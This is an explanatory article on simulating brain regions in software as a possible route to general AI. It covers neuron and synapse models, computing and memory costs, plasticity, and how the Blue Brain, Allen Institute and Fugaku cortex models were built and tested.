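# Simulating Brain Regions in Software as a Route to General AI, and How to Measure Progress

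## What it means to simulate part of a brain, and why some expect general AI from it

A brain simulation is a computer program that models the cells in brain tissue, the connections between them and the signals they exchange. Most simulations cover only part of a brain, often a single brain region, which is an area that anatomists define by its structure, cell types, connections or function. Neuroscientists build them mainly to study how healthy tissue works and how disease disturbs it. Some researchers also see them as steps toward general AI, meaning AI that can do the broad range of intellectual work that people can do, including unfamiliar tasks. The human brain already does that work, so a program that reproduced everything relevant in it should be able to do it too. Researchers disagree about what is relevant, how much of it has been reproduced, and whether modeling one region helps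 them simulate the rest of the brain.

### Neurons, synapses and regions

The neuron is the brain's main working cell. It has three parts, according to *Brain Basics*, a public guide from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS): dendrites, a cell body and an axon. The dendrites are branches that collect signals from other neurons, and the axon is a fibre that carries the cell's signal away. When inputs push the voltage across its membrane past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond. The spike travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it usually releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more likely to fire (at an excitatory synapse) or less likely (at an inhibitory one). Neuromodulators such as dopamine change how large groups of neurons respond.

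Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, new ones form, and old ones disappear. Brains learn through this plasticity, which works at several speeds. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum memo, distinguishes changes in a synapse's strength that fade within seconds from lasting changes that build up over minutes to hours. Synapses form and disappear over days to weeks.

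The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that nobody can properly justify this figure and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts about 16 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, because *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that the two structures together hold the vast majority of the brain's neurons.

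NINDS's *Know Your Brain* (2025) compares the brain to a group of experts who work together but have their own responsibilities. Six large structures come up again and again in the modelling work:

- The neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex, is the folded outer sheet of the two hemispheres. It serves perception, movement, thought and emotion.
- The cerebellum, tucked under the back of the hemispheres, coordinates movement and keeps posture and balance.
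- The hippocampus is a "memory indexer", in the words of NINDS: it sends memories out for long-term storage and retrieves them when necessary.
- The basal ganglia, clusters of nerve cells around the thalamus, start movements and integrate them. Many computational models also give them the job of learning which actions bring reward.
- The thalamus relays almost all the information that enters or leaves the cortex, as Mayfield Clinic's *Anatomy of the Brain* describes it.
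- The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord. It controls breathing, heartbeat and swallowing, and AboutKidsHealth's *An overview of the brain* adds that it relays messages for eye movement, hearing and balance.

### Simulation and emulation

A program can behave like a brain without working like one. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses two terms from computer science for this difference. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causes that produce them, at some chosen level of description. For example, an emulator for an old computer reproduces what the processor and memory did with stored information, without modeling the electronics underneath.

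They also put the distinction in symbols. Let a brain have a state $x(t)$ at time $t$, receive inputs $I$ and produce outputs $O(t)$:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

Here $f$ is the rule that updates the brain's state from one moment to the next, and $g$ is the rule that turns that state into output. The model has its own state, $X(t)$, and its own rules, $F$ and $G$. It simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if, in addition, $F$ equals $f$ once each state of the model is paired with one state of the brain. This extra condition rules out models in which a clever choice of $G$ makes the outputs agree even though $F$ is quite wrong.

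No brain model could meet the definition strictly, because as few as three neurons can produce chaos, in which tiny initial differences grow until the outputs no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model would then behave in a way that the original brain might have.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 2008 distinction almost word for word. An emulation behaves like the original "for the same underlying reasons". The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation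 of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it had none. More training on the same diary would not solve this problem, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it.

These terms are used less consistently than the definitions above suggest. Sandberg and Bostrom also use "simulation" for a model that has only some of the relevant properties, and "emulation" for one that has them all. In that usage, a model of rat cortex with realistic cells and guessed wiring is a simulation because it is incomplete, even though it is built to reproduce causes as well as outputs. Many neuroscientists use "simulation" more loosely, for any running software model of brain tissue, which makes emulation one kind of simulation. The diary model is a simulation only in the narrow sense of matching outputs without matching their causes.

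Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, has both called language models brain simulators and denied that they are. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), he calls them "widely successful brain simulation models", and in May 2026 he told the Allen Institute, a research non-profit in Seattle, that they are brain simulators "in a sense". In *Building Brains on a Computer*, he says they are not brain simulators because their architecture differs from the brain's. The facts are the same in all three places and only his use of the term differs, so it makes sense to ask what a writer means by "simulated" before arguing about whether a brain has been simulated.

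Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum requirements for calling a model an "emulation." They treat faithfulness, meaning how closely a model's predictions match biological measurements, as a separate quantity, so the label alone doesn't guarantee quality.

### Three routes from brain models to general AI

The most literal route is to copy a whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom describe scanning a particular brain in fine detail, translating the scan into a software model, and running it. They claim that the people doing this would need a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local update rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, but little understanding of how the brain thinks. It is possible to know how a piece of cortex is organised without knowing why it is organised that way. If intelligence arises from the parts and their interactions, a correct copy of those will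 produce it even if nobody can explain it.

The roadmap qualifies this claim. Researchers must know which data to collect, and enough about normal brain activity to recognise a faulty copy. The plan also assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level between the atom and the whole brain, finer detail stops affecting what happens above it, so a model can leave that detail out. They write that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

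*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* names experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms, as the main barrier to better brain models. The forum memo splits the missing data into two kinds. A scan would supply the wiring of one particular brain, much as a file of weights specifies an artificial neural network. Experiments would have to supply the rules by which neurons compute and change. The rules for slow plasticity are harder to get because the methods that resolve single synapses destroy the tissue and can image it only once. Most existing models therefore hold their synapses fixed, so they may behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but cannot learn or form new memories.

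*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still lists whole brain emulation as an alternative pathway to general AI that does not depend on progress in machine learning, and says the field has clearer milestones, such as scanning resolution and simulation speed. But the experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) doubted that whole brain emulations would come soon and thought they would probably come, if at all, in the distant future or after general AI. The Allen Institute puts human brain emulation a few decades away. If these estimates are right, whole brain emulation could work in principle but arrive too late to be the first general AI.

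Borrowing requires much less biological detail than copying. Engineers would work out how a region solves its problem and write the same method into ordinary software, which need not contain anything resembling a neuron. They would not have to scan a whole brain, and a single well-understood region could be useful by itself. But borrowing depends on understanding how the region works, which copying tries to do without. If engineers had a perfect emulation of the cerebellum that nobody could interpret, they could reuse the emulation but could not write its method into other software.

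In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons treats brain models as a way to find the computational solutions that evolution has reached, much as chemists have searched plants and animals for useful molecules. He also cites energy efficiency, noting that a fruit fly walks, flies, courts and fights on about 0.014 kilocalories over its entire life. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise expected partial results to be useful in pattern recognition and AI. In *The whole brain architecture approach*, Yamakawa (2021) cites two actual efforts. Hierarchical Temporal Memory set out to mimic the neocortex and how it learns, while the company DeepMind has referred to the brain at a more abstract level.

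One objection is that engineers may not need to borrow from the brain. Schons himself says that language models have surpassed people in many cognitive tasks, and he compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings. Anyone who borrows a method from the brain has to show that it adds something to software that already does well without it.

Assembling imitates the brain's overall plan. Developers build a machine-learning module for each part of the brain and connect the modules as the brain connects its parts, following a blueprint from the whole-brain architecture method. The premise is that these modules, each with a well-defined function, can together do what the brain does. Yamakawa's organisation, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative in Tokyo, has promoted this approach since 2015. He argues that designers could combine known computational mechanisms in a vast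 number of ways, and that few, if any, will yield general intelligence. The brain is one arrangement that works, so staying close to it reduces the number of designs to try.

Yamakawa accepts that simulating the physical processes in full could well reproduce human-like intelligence. He turns to modules because neuroscientists cannot yet observe the activity of a whole brain in enough detail. But assembling modules is also limited by missing data, because it needs a hypothesis about what every region computes, and researchers have described the operating principles of only a few. Modules built for one task tend to be hard to use for another, which is a serious weakness when the goal is general AI.

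Other proposals differ mainly in how they join the parts. *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* (2021) proposes training the modules together as a single system. *Brain-inspired AI Agent* (2024) models cortical areas as functional modules, with different modules and pathways active for different tasks. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) suggests a central hub modelled on the frontoparietal network, a set of brain areas that routes information according to the task. The case for each proposed design depends on whether the assembled system can do things its modules cannot do separately.

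### Why each route needs its own evidence

A model of the hippocampus can be tested differently for copying, borrowing and assembling, and it could pass any one of these tests while failing the other two. For copying, the model must respond as the real tissue does, including when experimenters silence some of its cells, and its synapses must change as real ones do. It doesn't have to be useful as a memory device. For borrowing, the test is whether a program that uses the hippocampus's method remembers better than the same program without it. For assembling, the model must accept signals from a neocortex module and return something that module can use, on tasks that neither was built for.

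Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap divides success in copying a brain into levels. The lowest are a parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines them. Above these comes a model that shows basic brain-like activity, such as the slow waves of sleep, and then one with the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity. Copying produces general AI only at that level. The hierarchy does not include emulations of single regions, which Sandberg and Bostrom call "partial brain emulations" and treat as useful milestones. A good model of one region can show that the chosen data and level of detail are sufficient for that tissue, but it does not have a proportional share of general intelligence.

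To judge a claim about a simulated region, a reader needs to know which region the model covers, how detailed it is, and how the researchers tested it. "Visual cortex" may mean all the visual areas or only V1, the first of them, and Yamakawa's scheme allows either to count as one circuit. A model of a given region may use one variable for the average activity of a million cells, or it may model each of those cells separately. A correct prediction of what happens when researchers interfere with the tissue is much stronger evidence for a model than agreement with the data they used to tune it.

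The remaining question is whether the model counts as a partial emulation, a source of methods or a module in a larger system. Even "whole brain" has no fixed meaning. Zanichelli and colleagues require 90 percent of the neurons in one edition of their report, while the web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sets the threshold at 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has offered the number of simulated regions as a measure of progress, but that number is hard to interpret without answers to all four questions for each model.

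## Choosing the level of detail and working out the computing cost

Anyone modelling a brain region has to choose the model's smallest unit: a population of neurons, a single neuron, a stretch of one neuron's dendrite, or a molecule. This choice largely determines how much computing the model needs. It also determines what the modellers must find out, because someone has to measure or guess the properties of every part they include.

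Sandberg and Bostrom arrange the options as a ladder of eleven levels, adapted from one that John Fiala introduced at their 2007 workshop.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Computational modules, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions as functional modules, and the connections between them |
| 3 | Populations of neurons, by their average activity |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and the changing states of their synapses |
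| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolic products |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8 | How proteins have joined into complexes |
| 9 | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules and their random behaviour |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Computing demands rise steeply towards level 11, but the modeller needs to understand less. Physicists understand the mechanics of molecules well, but nobody can yet write down what most brain regions compute. The data needed also change, from a small number of very complicated facts near level 1 to a huge number of simple ones, such as the position of each molecule, near level 11.

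### From population averages to molecules

A population-rate model (level 3) has one variable for the average firing rate of each group of neurons. The rate rises with input from other groups and falls when the input stops. If modellers divide a region of a million neurons into 20 groups, they have at most 400 connections to specify, and a laptop can run the model. The model leaves out the timing of individual spikes and all differences between cells in a group, so it cannot predict the effect of silencing a particular neuron.

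Point neurons (level 4) restore the individual cell. The most common version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

$$\tau_m \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here $V$ is the voltage across the cell's membrane, $V_{\text{rest}}$ is its resting value, $I(t)$ is the incoming current at time $t$, and $R$ is the membrane's resistance. The time constant $\tau_m$ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, this takes between 4 and 40 arithmetic operations per neuron for each millisecond of brain time. The equation omits ion channels and dendrites, and it cannot produce bursts of spikes or a varying threshold. Eugene Izhikevich's model adds a second variable for recovery and reproduces bursting and several other firing patterns with four parameters, but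 its behaviour can change with the simulation's time step.

In both models the programmer puts the spike in by hand. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived it from the membrane itself in 1952, using experiments on the giant axon of the squid:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I(t) - \bar g_{\text{Na}}\,m^3h\,(V-E_{\text{Na}}) - \bar g_{\text{K}}\,n^4\,(V-E_{\text{K}}) - g_L\,(V-E_L)$$

$C$ is the membrane's capacitance, meaning the charge it stores per volt. The last three terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each $g$ is a conductance, which measures how easily current passes; the bar marks its maximum, when every channel is open. Each $E$ is the voltage at which that current stops and reverses. The variables $m$, $h$ and $n$ run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates have opened. Each follows an equation of its own:

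$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha_x(V)\,(1-x) - \beta_x(V)\,x, \qquad x \in \{m, h, n\}$$

where $\alpha_x$ and $\beta_x$ are the rates at which gates open and close at voltage $V$. As the voltage rises, sodium gates open and drive it higher, then $h$ falls and shuts the sodium current off while potassium channels open and bring the voltage down. This sequence is the spike. It costs from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond, and the equation still gives the whole cell a single voltage.

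Multi-compartment neurons (level 5) drop that last simplification. The modeller cuts the dendrites and axon into segments, gives each segment its own voltage and channels, and adds a current between neighbours proportional to their voltage difference:

$$C_j\frac{dV_j}{dt} = I_j(t) - I_{\text{ion},j} + \sum_k g_{jk}\,(V_k - V_j)$$

$I_{\text{ion},j}$ is the total channel current in segment $j$, and $g_{jk}$ is the conductance between segments $j$ and $k$. One branch can now produce a local spike that does not spread to the rest of the cell. A model may have two segments or several thousand, but it still leaves out most of the cell's chemistry.

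Molecular dynamics (level 10) follows individual atoms, for example as an ion passes through a channel. These simulations usually cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, and a few microseconds at best, whereas channels often take milliseconds or longer to open and close. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. They expect molecular simulations to supply numbers for coarser models instead.

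Synapses offer a similar choice. In the cheapest version, each incoming spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's current at once. Real responses rise and fade, and many modellers describe them with an alpha function:

$$g_{\text{syn}}(t) = g_{\max}\,\frac{t}{\tau_s}\,e^{\,1 - t/\tau_s}$$

The conductance $g_{\text{syn}}$ reaches its peak, $g_{\max}$, at a time $\tau_s$ after the spike arrives and then decays. The Tsodyks-Markram model adds short-term changes in synaptic strength. Each spike uses up part of a pool of transmitter, and the pool refills over the next second or so.

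### The cost of a million neurons

Take a region of 1 million neurons that each receive 5,000 synapses and fire at 5 Hz, or five times a second:

$$10^6 \times 5{,}000 = 5\times10^9 \text{ synapses}$$

$$5\times10^9 \times 5 = 2.5\times10^{10} \text{ synaptic events per second}$$

Suppose the program stores two 4-byte numbers for each synapse, one for its strength and one to identify the receiving neuron. At 8 bytes each, 5 billion synapses fill 40 gigabytes. One Blackwell Ultra, a recent graphics processor (GPU) with 288 gigabytes of memory, could hold the whole region. Storing one voltage per neuron adds only 4 megabytes.

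The amount of arithmetic needed to simulate the region depends on the neuron model and on when the program updates its synapses. In an event-driven program, a synapse needs no computation until a spike arrives. This works even for responses that fade gradually, because a neuron's synapses can share one decaying running total, and each spike adds to it. A time-based program that treats every synapse separately must update all 5 billion at every step, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. That is 10,000 updates per synapse per second, 2,000 times the five that an event-driven program would need.

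The table assumes two operations per synapse update and 1,000 operations per millisecond for each Hodgkin-Huxley compartment.

| Part of the model | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Neurons: leaky integrate-and-fire | 4–40 billion |
| Neurons: Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1 trillion |
| Neurons: Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | 5 trillion |
| Neurons: Hodgkin-Huxley, 1,000 compartments | 1,000 trillion |
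| Synapses: updated when a spike arrives | 50 billion |
| Synapses: updated every 0.1 ms | 100 trillion |

With the simplest neurons, the synapses take more computation than the neurons, whether they are event-driven or updated at every step. With five compartments per neuron and event-driven synapses, the neurons take a hundred times more computation than the synapses. If the program updates every synapse at every step, the synapses take more until each neuron has about a hundred compartments. Wang and Aimone (2024) describe the same balance for whole brains in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*. They write that communication between synapses is now the main burden, but that adding learning and realistic dendrites could eventually make neurons the larger one.

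Extra compartments affect memory less. A basic Hodgkin-Huxley compartment has four changing variables, which take up 16 bytes, so even 1,000 compartments per neuron would add only 16 gigabytes to the region's 40. Models with more kinds of channel need more memory.

### The human brain and the memory wall

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for simulating a human brain ranged from $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ operations per second, depending on the level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues consider two reference scenarios: a lower bound with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and alpha-function synapses, and a "moderately complex" scenario with five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and Tsodyks-Markram synapses. They stress that even the second is far from full biological realism, which might take hundreds of compartments per neuron, and that neither includes neuromodulators or non-neuronal cells.

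On their report's web page, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale simulation would need about 10 exaflops ($10^{19}$ operations per second) and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, but they don't split these totals by scenario. Schons gives the same totals for a model made of the simplest possible neurons and estimates that it would need 20,000 GPUs, so the totals are best treated as a minimum. For the five-compartment scenario, the full report puts the memory requirement near the capability of Colossus, a cluster that the company xAI built with 100,000 GPUs and a theoretical peak above 100 exaflops.

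These numbers are rough. For a mouse brain, one figure caption in the full report lists about 0.1 petaflops ($10^{14}$ operations per second), while the web page lists 5 to 10 petaflops. Synapse updates may explain the gap. The web page's density of 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre implies about 220 billion in a mouse brain, and updating each one 10,000 times a second with two to four operations takes roughly 4 to 9 petaflops. If so, the two figures describe different ways of simulating the same brain. All these estimates exclude the cost of fitting the model to data, which Zanichelli and colleagues could not estimate reliably.

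The largest attempt so far suggests that arithmetic is no longer the main obstacle. In 2024 Wenlian Lu and colleagues at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 GPUs. The program ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, depending on the firing rate. Schons attributes the slowdown mainly to communication, because GPUs stood idle until data arrived from other GPUs. The team had already reduced the traffic by connecting GPUs directly only within local groups and routing messages between groups through a bridge. Wang and Aimone estimate that the model had about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of the arithmetic capacity of an exascale machine, which performs $10^{18}$ operations a second. They conclude that the largest computers are roughly big enough to model every synapse at that level of simplicity.

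Simulations run into memory bandwidth limits because they do little arithmetic with each number they fetch. In the million-neuron example, updating every synapse at every step means reading 40 gigabytes 10,000 times a second, or 400 terabytes a second. That is four bytes for every operation. Chip designers have improved arithmetic much faster than data transfer, leaving a gap that engineers call the memory wall. Every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold.

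Splitting a simulated brain across many chips provides more memory, but the chips then have to communicate, because one neuron's 5,000 targets may be on hundreds of them. If the chips exchange spikes at every 0.1-millisecond step, a real-time simulation has to finish each exchange within 0.1 milliseconds. A 2020 analysis cited by Zanichelli and colleagues found that memory bandwidth and communication delays were key bottlenecks for every type of neuron it covered, from point neurons to multi-compartment ones.

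Event-driven programs ease both problems. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that they would cut the arithmetic by several orders of magnitude, even if five-compartment neurons still needed an update at every step. The savings shrink in dense networks that fire often, because tracking the events then takes a lot of computation. Some companies have built chips for event-driven computing, but these still have few synapses per neuron. Intel's Hala Point system holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, or about 110 synapses per neuron.

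### How much detail is enough

At the 2007 workshop, an informal poll put the detail needed for whole brain emulation at levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that levels 8 to 9 might be necessary at first. Sandberg and Bostrom consider it plausible that a simple rule for a synapse's effect could replace its detailed chemistry. They think it less likely that modellers could replace individual neurons with minicolumns, small vertical groups of cortical cells.

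They also cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it sensed. This is good evidence against models that average over populations of neurons, but weak evidence against point-neuron models, because they also represent each cell and its spikes.

A better argument for more detail comes from Beniaguev's 2023 thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, which includes work he published with Idan Segev and Michael London in 2021. They trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed model of one layer 5 cortical neuron from its inputs. The network needed five to eight layers to do this accurately. A point neuron resembles a single unit in such a network, so by this measure it misses most of what the cell can do. Beniaguev attributes the complexity to the shape of the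 dendrites and to their ion channels, especially those of NMDA receptors. These channels pass current only when transmitter arrives at a stretch of dendrite whose voltage is already raised, so the effect of one input depends on recent inputs nearby.

The result shows how complicated the neuron's responses can be, but not how much of that complexity a brain region uses. If the inputs that reach the cell in a living animal rarely trigger its more elaborate responses, a simpler neuron could replace it without changing what the region does. The neuron being imitated was itself a model, so the finding depends on how accurately that model represents dendrites. The number of layers also depends partly on the kind of network used to imitate the neuron.

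A project that copies a brain has to keep whatever the dendrites contribute, but one that borrows the brain's methods could use several layers of ordinary artificial units for each neuron, as Beniaguev and his colleagues did. The second project would need more units per neuron, but perhaps no new kind of unit.

One argument for simpler neuron models is that a few compartments may be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues, citing a 2020 analysis by Joseph Carlsmith, write that two to five are thought to capture the interaction between dendrites and cell body in many situations. Beniaguev's own later work also points to an intermediate level of detail. He added two features to an integrate-and-fire neuron: several contacts from each incoming axon, and the delay and smoothing that dendrites impose on signals. With a simple learning rule, the neuron could then produce precisely timed spikes in response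 to particular input patterns.

Missing data are the other reason to keep model neurons simple. Each added channel or compartment brings parameters that modelers must set, and quite different settings can produce the same recorded activity. A detailed model with guessed parameters may therefore match the recordings even when the guesses are wrong, and can be less reliable than a simple model whose few parameters come from measurements.

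Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that only experiments can settle how much detail is necessary. Beniaguev proposes training networks of realistic neurons on specific tasks to find out which biological features matter for which computations. The necessary level of detail could well differ between regions, and between uses of a model of the same region.

### Plasticity as a separate choice

A model can have thousands of compartments per neuron and still be unable to learn. The equations for neurons and synapses describe how signals travel through a network, and learning requires further rules that change the network. A common one is spike-timing-dependent plasticity:

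$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A_+\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau_+} & \Delta t > 0 \\ -A_-\,e^{\Delta t/\tau_-} & \Delta t < 0 \end{cases}$$

$\Delta w$ is the change in a synapse's strength, and $\Delta t$ is the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's. The synapse strengthens if the sender fires first and weakens if it fires second. $A_+$ and $A_-$ set the largest change in each direction, and $\tau_+$ and $\tau_-$, typically tens of milliseconds, set how close together the spikes must be to have much effect.

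In the million-neuron region, this rule doubles the number of synapse updates to 50 billion a second, because each synapse now changes when either of its neurons fires. The program must also write the new strengths back to memory, which adds to the memory traffic that already limits large simulations. The rule cannot account for the effects of firing frequency or bursts. More elaborate models derive these effects from interactions among several spikes or from the flow of calcium into the cell. Rules that strengthen synapses between neurons active together also need a stabilising mechanism, or the strengths grow without limit.

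Speed matters more for learning than for most other uses of a model. Wang and Aimone argue that researchers ideally need simulations much faster than real time, because the slowest changes in the brain take months. The 2024 human-scale run covered about five minutes of brain time. At that run's speed, one simulated day would take two to four months.

These costs, along with the missing data on slow plasticity, give modellers a reason to keep long-term synaptic strengths fixed, as most large models do. Both reference scenarios in the 2025 report also keep them fixed, since they use Tsodyks-Markram synapses, whose effects fade within seconds. The report's web page does not list plasticity among the minimum requirements for an emulation, but Schons argues in his own essay that any viable brain emulation must include it.

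Whether a model can use fixed synapses depends on its purpose. A model of visual cortex can respond correctly to a moving pattern without changing its synapses, and a copied brain could in principle keep the skills the original had learned. But a hippocampus model with fixed synapses cannot store a lasting new memory, and a whole brain with fixed synapses could not learn the new skills that general AI would need.

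## Building a piece of cortex from measured cells

Nobody has measured every neuron and synapse in a cortical region, so researchers building a detailed model of one measure a sample of its cells and write rules that generate the rest. The Blue Brain Project, based at the Swiss university EPFL, developed this procedure on rat somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. The Allen Institute used a similar procedure for the mouse's primary visual cortex. In 2025, Japanese and American researchers ran a model of the whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. How far to trust each model depends on which parts came from measurements and which from rules.

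### From a sample of cells to a running model

The modellers begin by sorting neurons into types. Experimenters trace the branching shapes of individual cells and record how cells in slices of living tissue respond to injected current. The Blue Brain model that Henry Markram and colleagues published in 2015 has 55 shape types, according to *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity*, and its successor has 60. To turn a shape into a working neuron, a fitting program adjusts the density of ion channels in each part of the cell until the model fires like the recorded cells, so these densities are inferred rather than measured.

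The modellers then fill a virtual block of tissue with cells. A program places the cell bodies to match anatomists' measurements of each cortical layer's thickness and cell density, and gives each cell a copy of a traced shape. *Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link* describes versions that the 2015 team built from the layer heights and cell densities of five different animals, and another built from averages.

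Modellers often use data from animals of a different species or age than the one they are modelling. For their later model of a young rat's cortex, the Blue Brain researchers borrowed some measurements from mice and some from adult rats. They also applied data from the hind-limb and whisker areas to the whole modelled region, as Zanichelli and colleagues report.

Wiring requires the most guesswork. A program finds the places where one model neuron's axon passes close to another's dendrite and treats each as a possible synapse. It then deletes candidates until the density of synapses and the number of synapses per connected pair match experimental counts. The 31,346 neurons of the 2015 model form about 980 million ordered pairs, of which the program connected about 8 million. Experiments constrained the number of connections, but the program determined which cells to connect. The team published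 seven different wirings that all satisfied the same statistics.

The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac criticised this as "bootstrap" logic that yields a brain whose connections are realistic only statistically. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the method assumes neurons connect mainly because they are close together. If real axons bypass some neighbours and preferentially connect to others, the model could have the right number of synapses but the wrong circuit.

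Each synapse also needs a strength and a time course. Experimenters measure these by recording from two connected neurons in a slice, making one fire, and watching the other's response. They have done this for only some pairs of cell types, so the modellers apply each result to all similar pairs and estimate the others. Blue Brain also modelled short-term changes in synaptic strength.

A block of cortex cut out of its brain has lost most of its input. According to *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity*, neurons in the newer Blue Brain model have realistic numbers of synapses from their neighbours but still lack most of their synapses, which would come from regions outside the model. The modellers replace them with a randomly varying conductance at each cell body, generated by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process:

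$$dg = \frac{\mu - g}{\tau}\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

Here $g$ is the conductance, $\mu$ is its mean and $\tau$ is the time it takes to drift back towards that mean. The parameter $\sigma$ sets the size of the random kicks $dW$, and the variance of $g$ settles at $\sigma^2\tau/2$. For each layer and cell type, an algorithm picks a mean and variance that make the network fire at low, irregular rates, as cortex does in a living animal. Every neuron receives independent noise, which cannot reproduce the way one axon from another region can drive many cells at once in a real brain.

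Finally, the modellers run the program and compare its activity with recordings from living animals. Realistic firing rates do not test the model if the modellers adjusted the noise or the synapses to produce them.

### The rat and mouse models

| Model | Tissue | Neurons | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain, 2015 | A small block of rat somatosensory cortex | 31,346, multi-compartment | Closeness of axons and dendrites |
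| Blue Brain, later version | 36 cubic millimetres of rat somatosensory cortex | 4.2 million, multi-compartment | The same, with connections between nearby areas |
| Allen Institute, 2020 | Part of mouse primary visual cortex | About 52,000 multi-compartment and 179,000 point neurons | Statistics from several physiological datasets |
| Fugaku, 2025 | The whole mouse cortex | About 9 million, multi-compartment | An atlas of connections between areas |

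The later Blue Brain model has 14.2 billion synapses. Its physiology paper, *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026), appeared in the journal eLife in January. Anyone can download a part of the model containing 211,712 neurons. The group had also shared the 2015 model's neurons and connection tables on a website, introduced in *The neocortical microcircuit collaboration portal* (Ramaswamy, Courcol and colleagues, 2015).

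Zanichelli and colleagues describe several tests of the larger model. Its spontaneous activity resembled that of living cortex. The researchers also stimulated the model's inputs from the thalamus to imitate a whisker movement, and the responses matched recordings at the scale of milliseconds, with separate settings for awake and anaesthetised animals. They then held selected model neurons at a voltage too low for them to fire, and the rest of the network changed as networks in animals had when researchers silenced neurons with light.

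The silencing test is the most informative of these because it interferes with the circuit. The others are weaker. The team recreated five laboratory experiments but used two of them to calibrate the model, and *Cortical cell assemblies* lists realistic responses to whisker stimuli among the goals of the tuning. Zanichelli and colleagues also point out that the model represents somatosensory cortex outside the whisker area, yet some of its main tests used whisker stimulation and others used stimuli typical of visual cortex.

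The Allen Institute's model, which Yazan Billeh and colleagues published in 2020, draws more of its data from the species and region it represents. It has a column of multi-compartment neurons with a 400-micrometre radius, surrounded by a ring of point neurons. The ring provides neighbours for cells near the column's edge, so they don't behave as if the cortex stopped there.

The model also takes visual input. A separate module applies filters to a movie, based on how cells in the thalamus respond to light and movement, and converts the result into spikes that drive the cortical neurons. Random background noise can imitate the amount of missing input, but it contains no visual information. With the module, researchers can show the same movie to the model and to a mouse.

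Billeh's team adjusted the connections layer by layer until the model's firing resembled recordings from Neuropixels probes, thin electrodes that pick up many neurons at once. They tested the model with drifting gratings, which are patterns of moving stripes, and compared its firing rates and its preferences for orientation and direction with those of the mouse across layers and cell classes. Because they had tuned the model to match recorded firing, its agreement on average rates is weak evidence that it is accurate. They learned more from building versions with different circuit rules and seeing which ones responded like the mouse. This led to predictions about how visual cortex is wired, some of which independent experiments later confirmed.

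The model failed a different comparison in 2023, when Atle Rimehaug and colleagues examined its current source density, which shows where electric current enters and leaves cells at each depth of the cortex. The pattern did not match the recordings, even though the model's firing had looked reasonable, so comparing spikes alone would not have revealed the problem. To improve the match, they changed connection strengths and added feedback of the kind that visual cortex receives from other areas.

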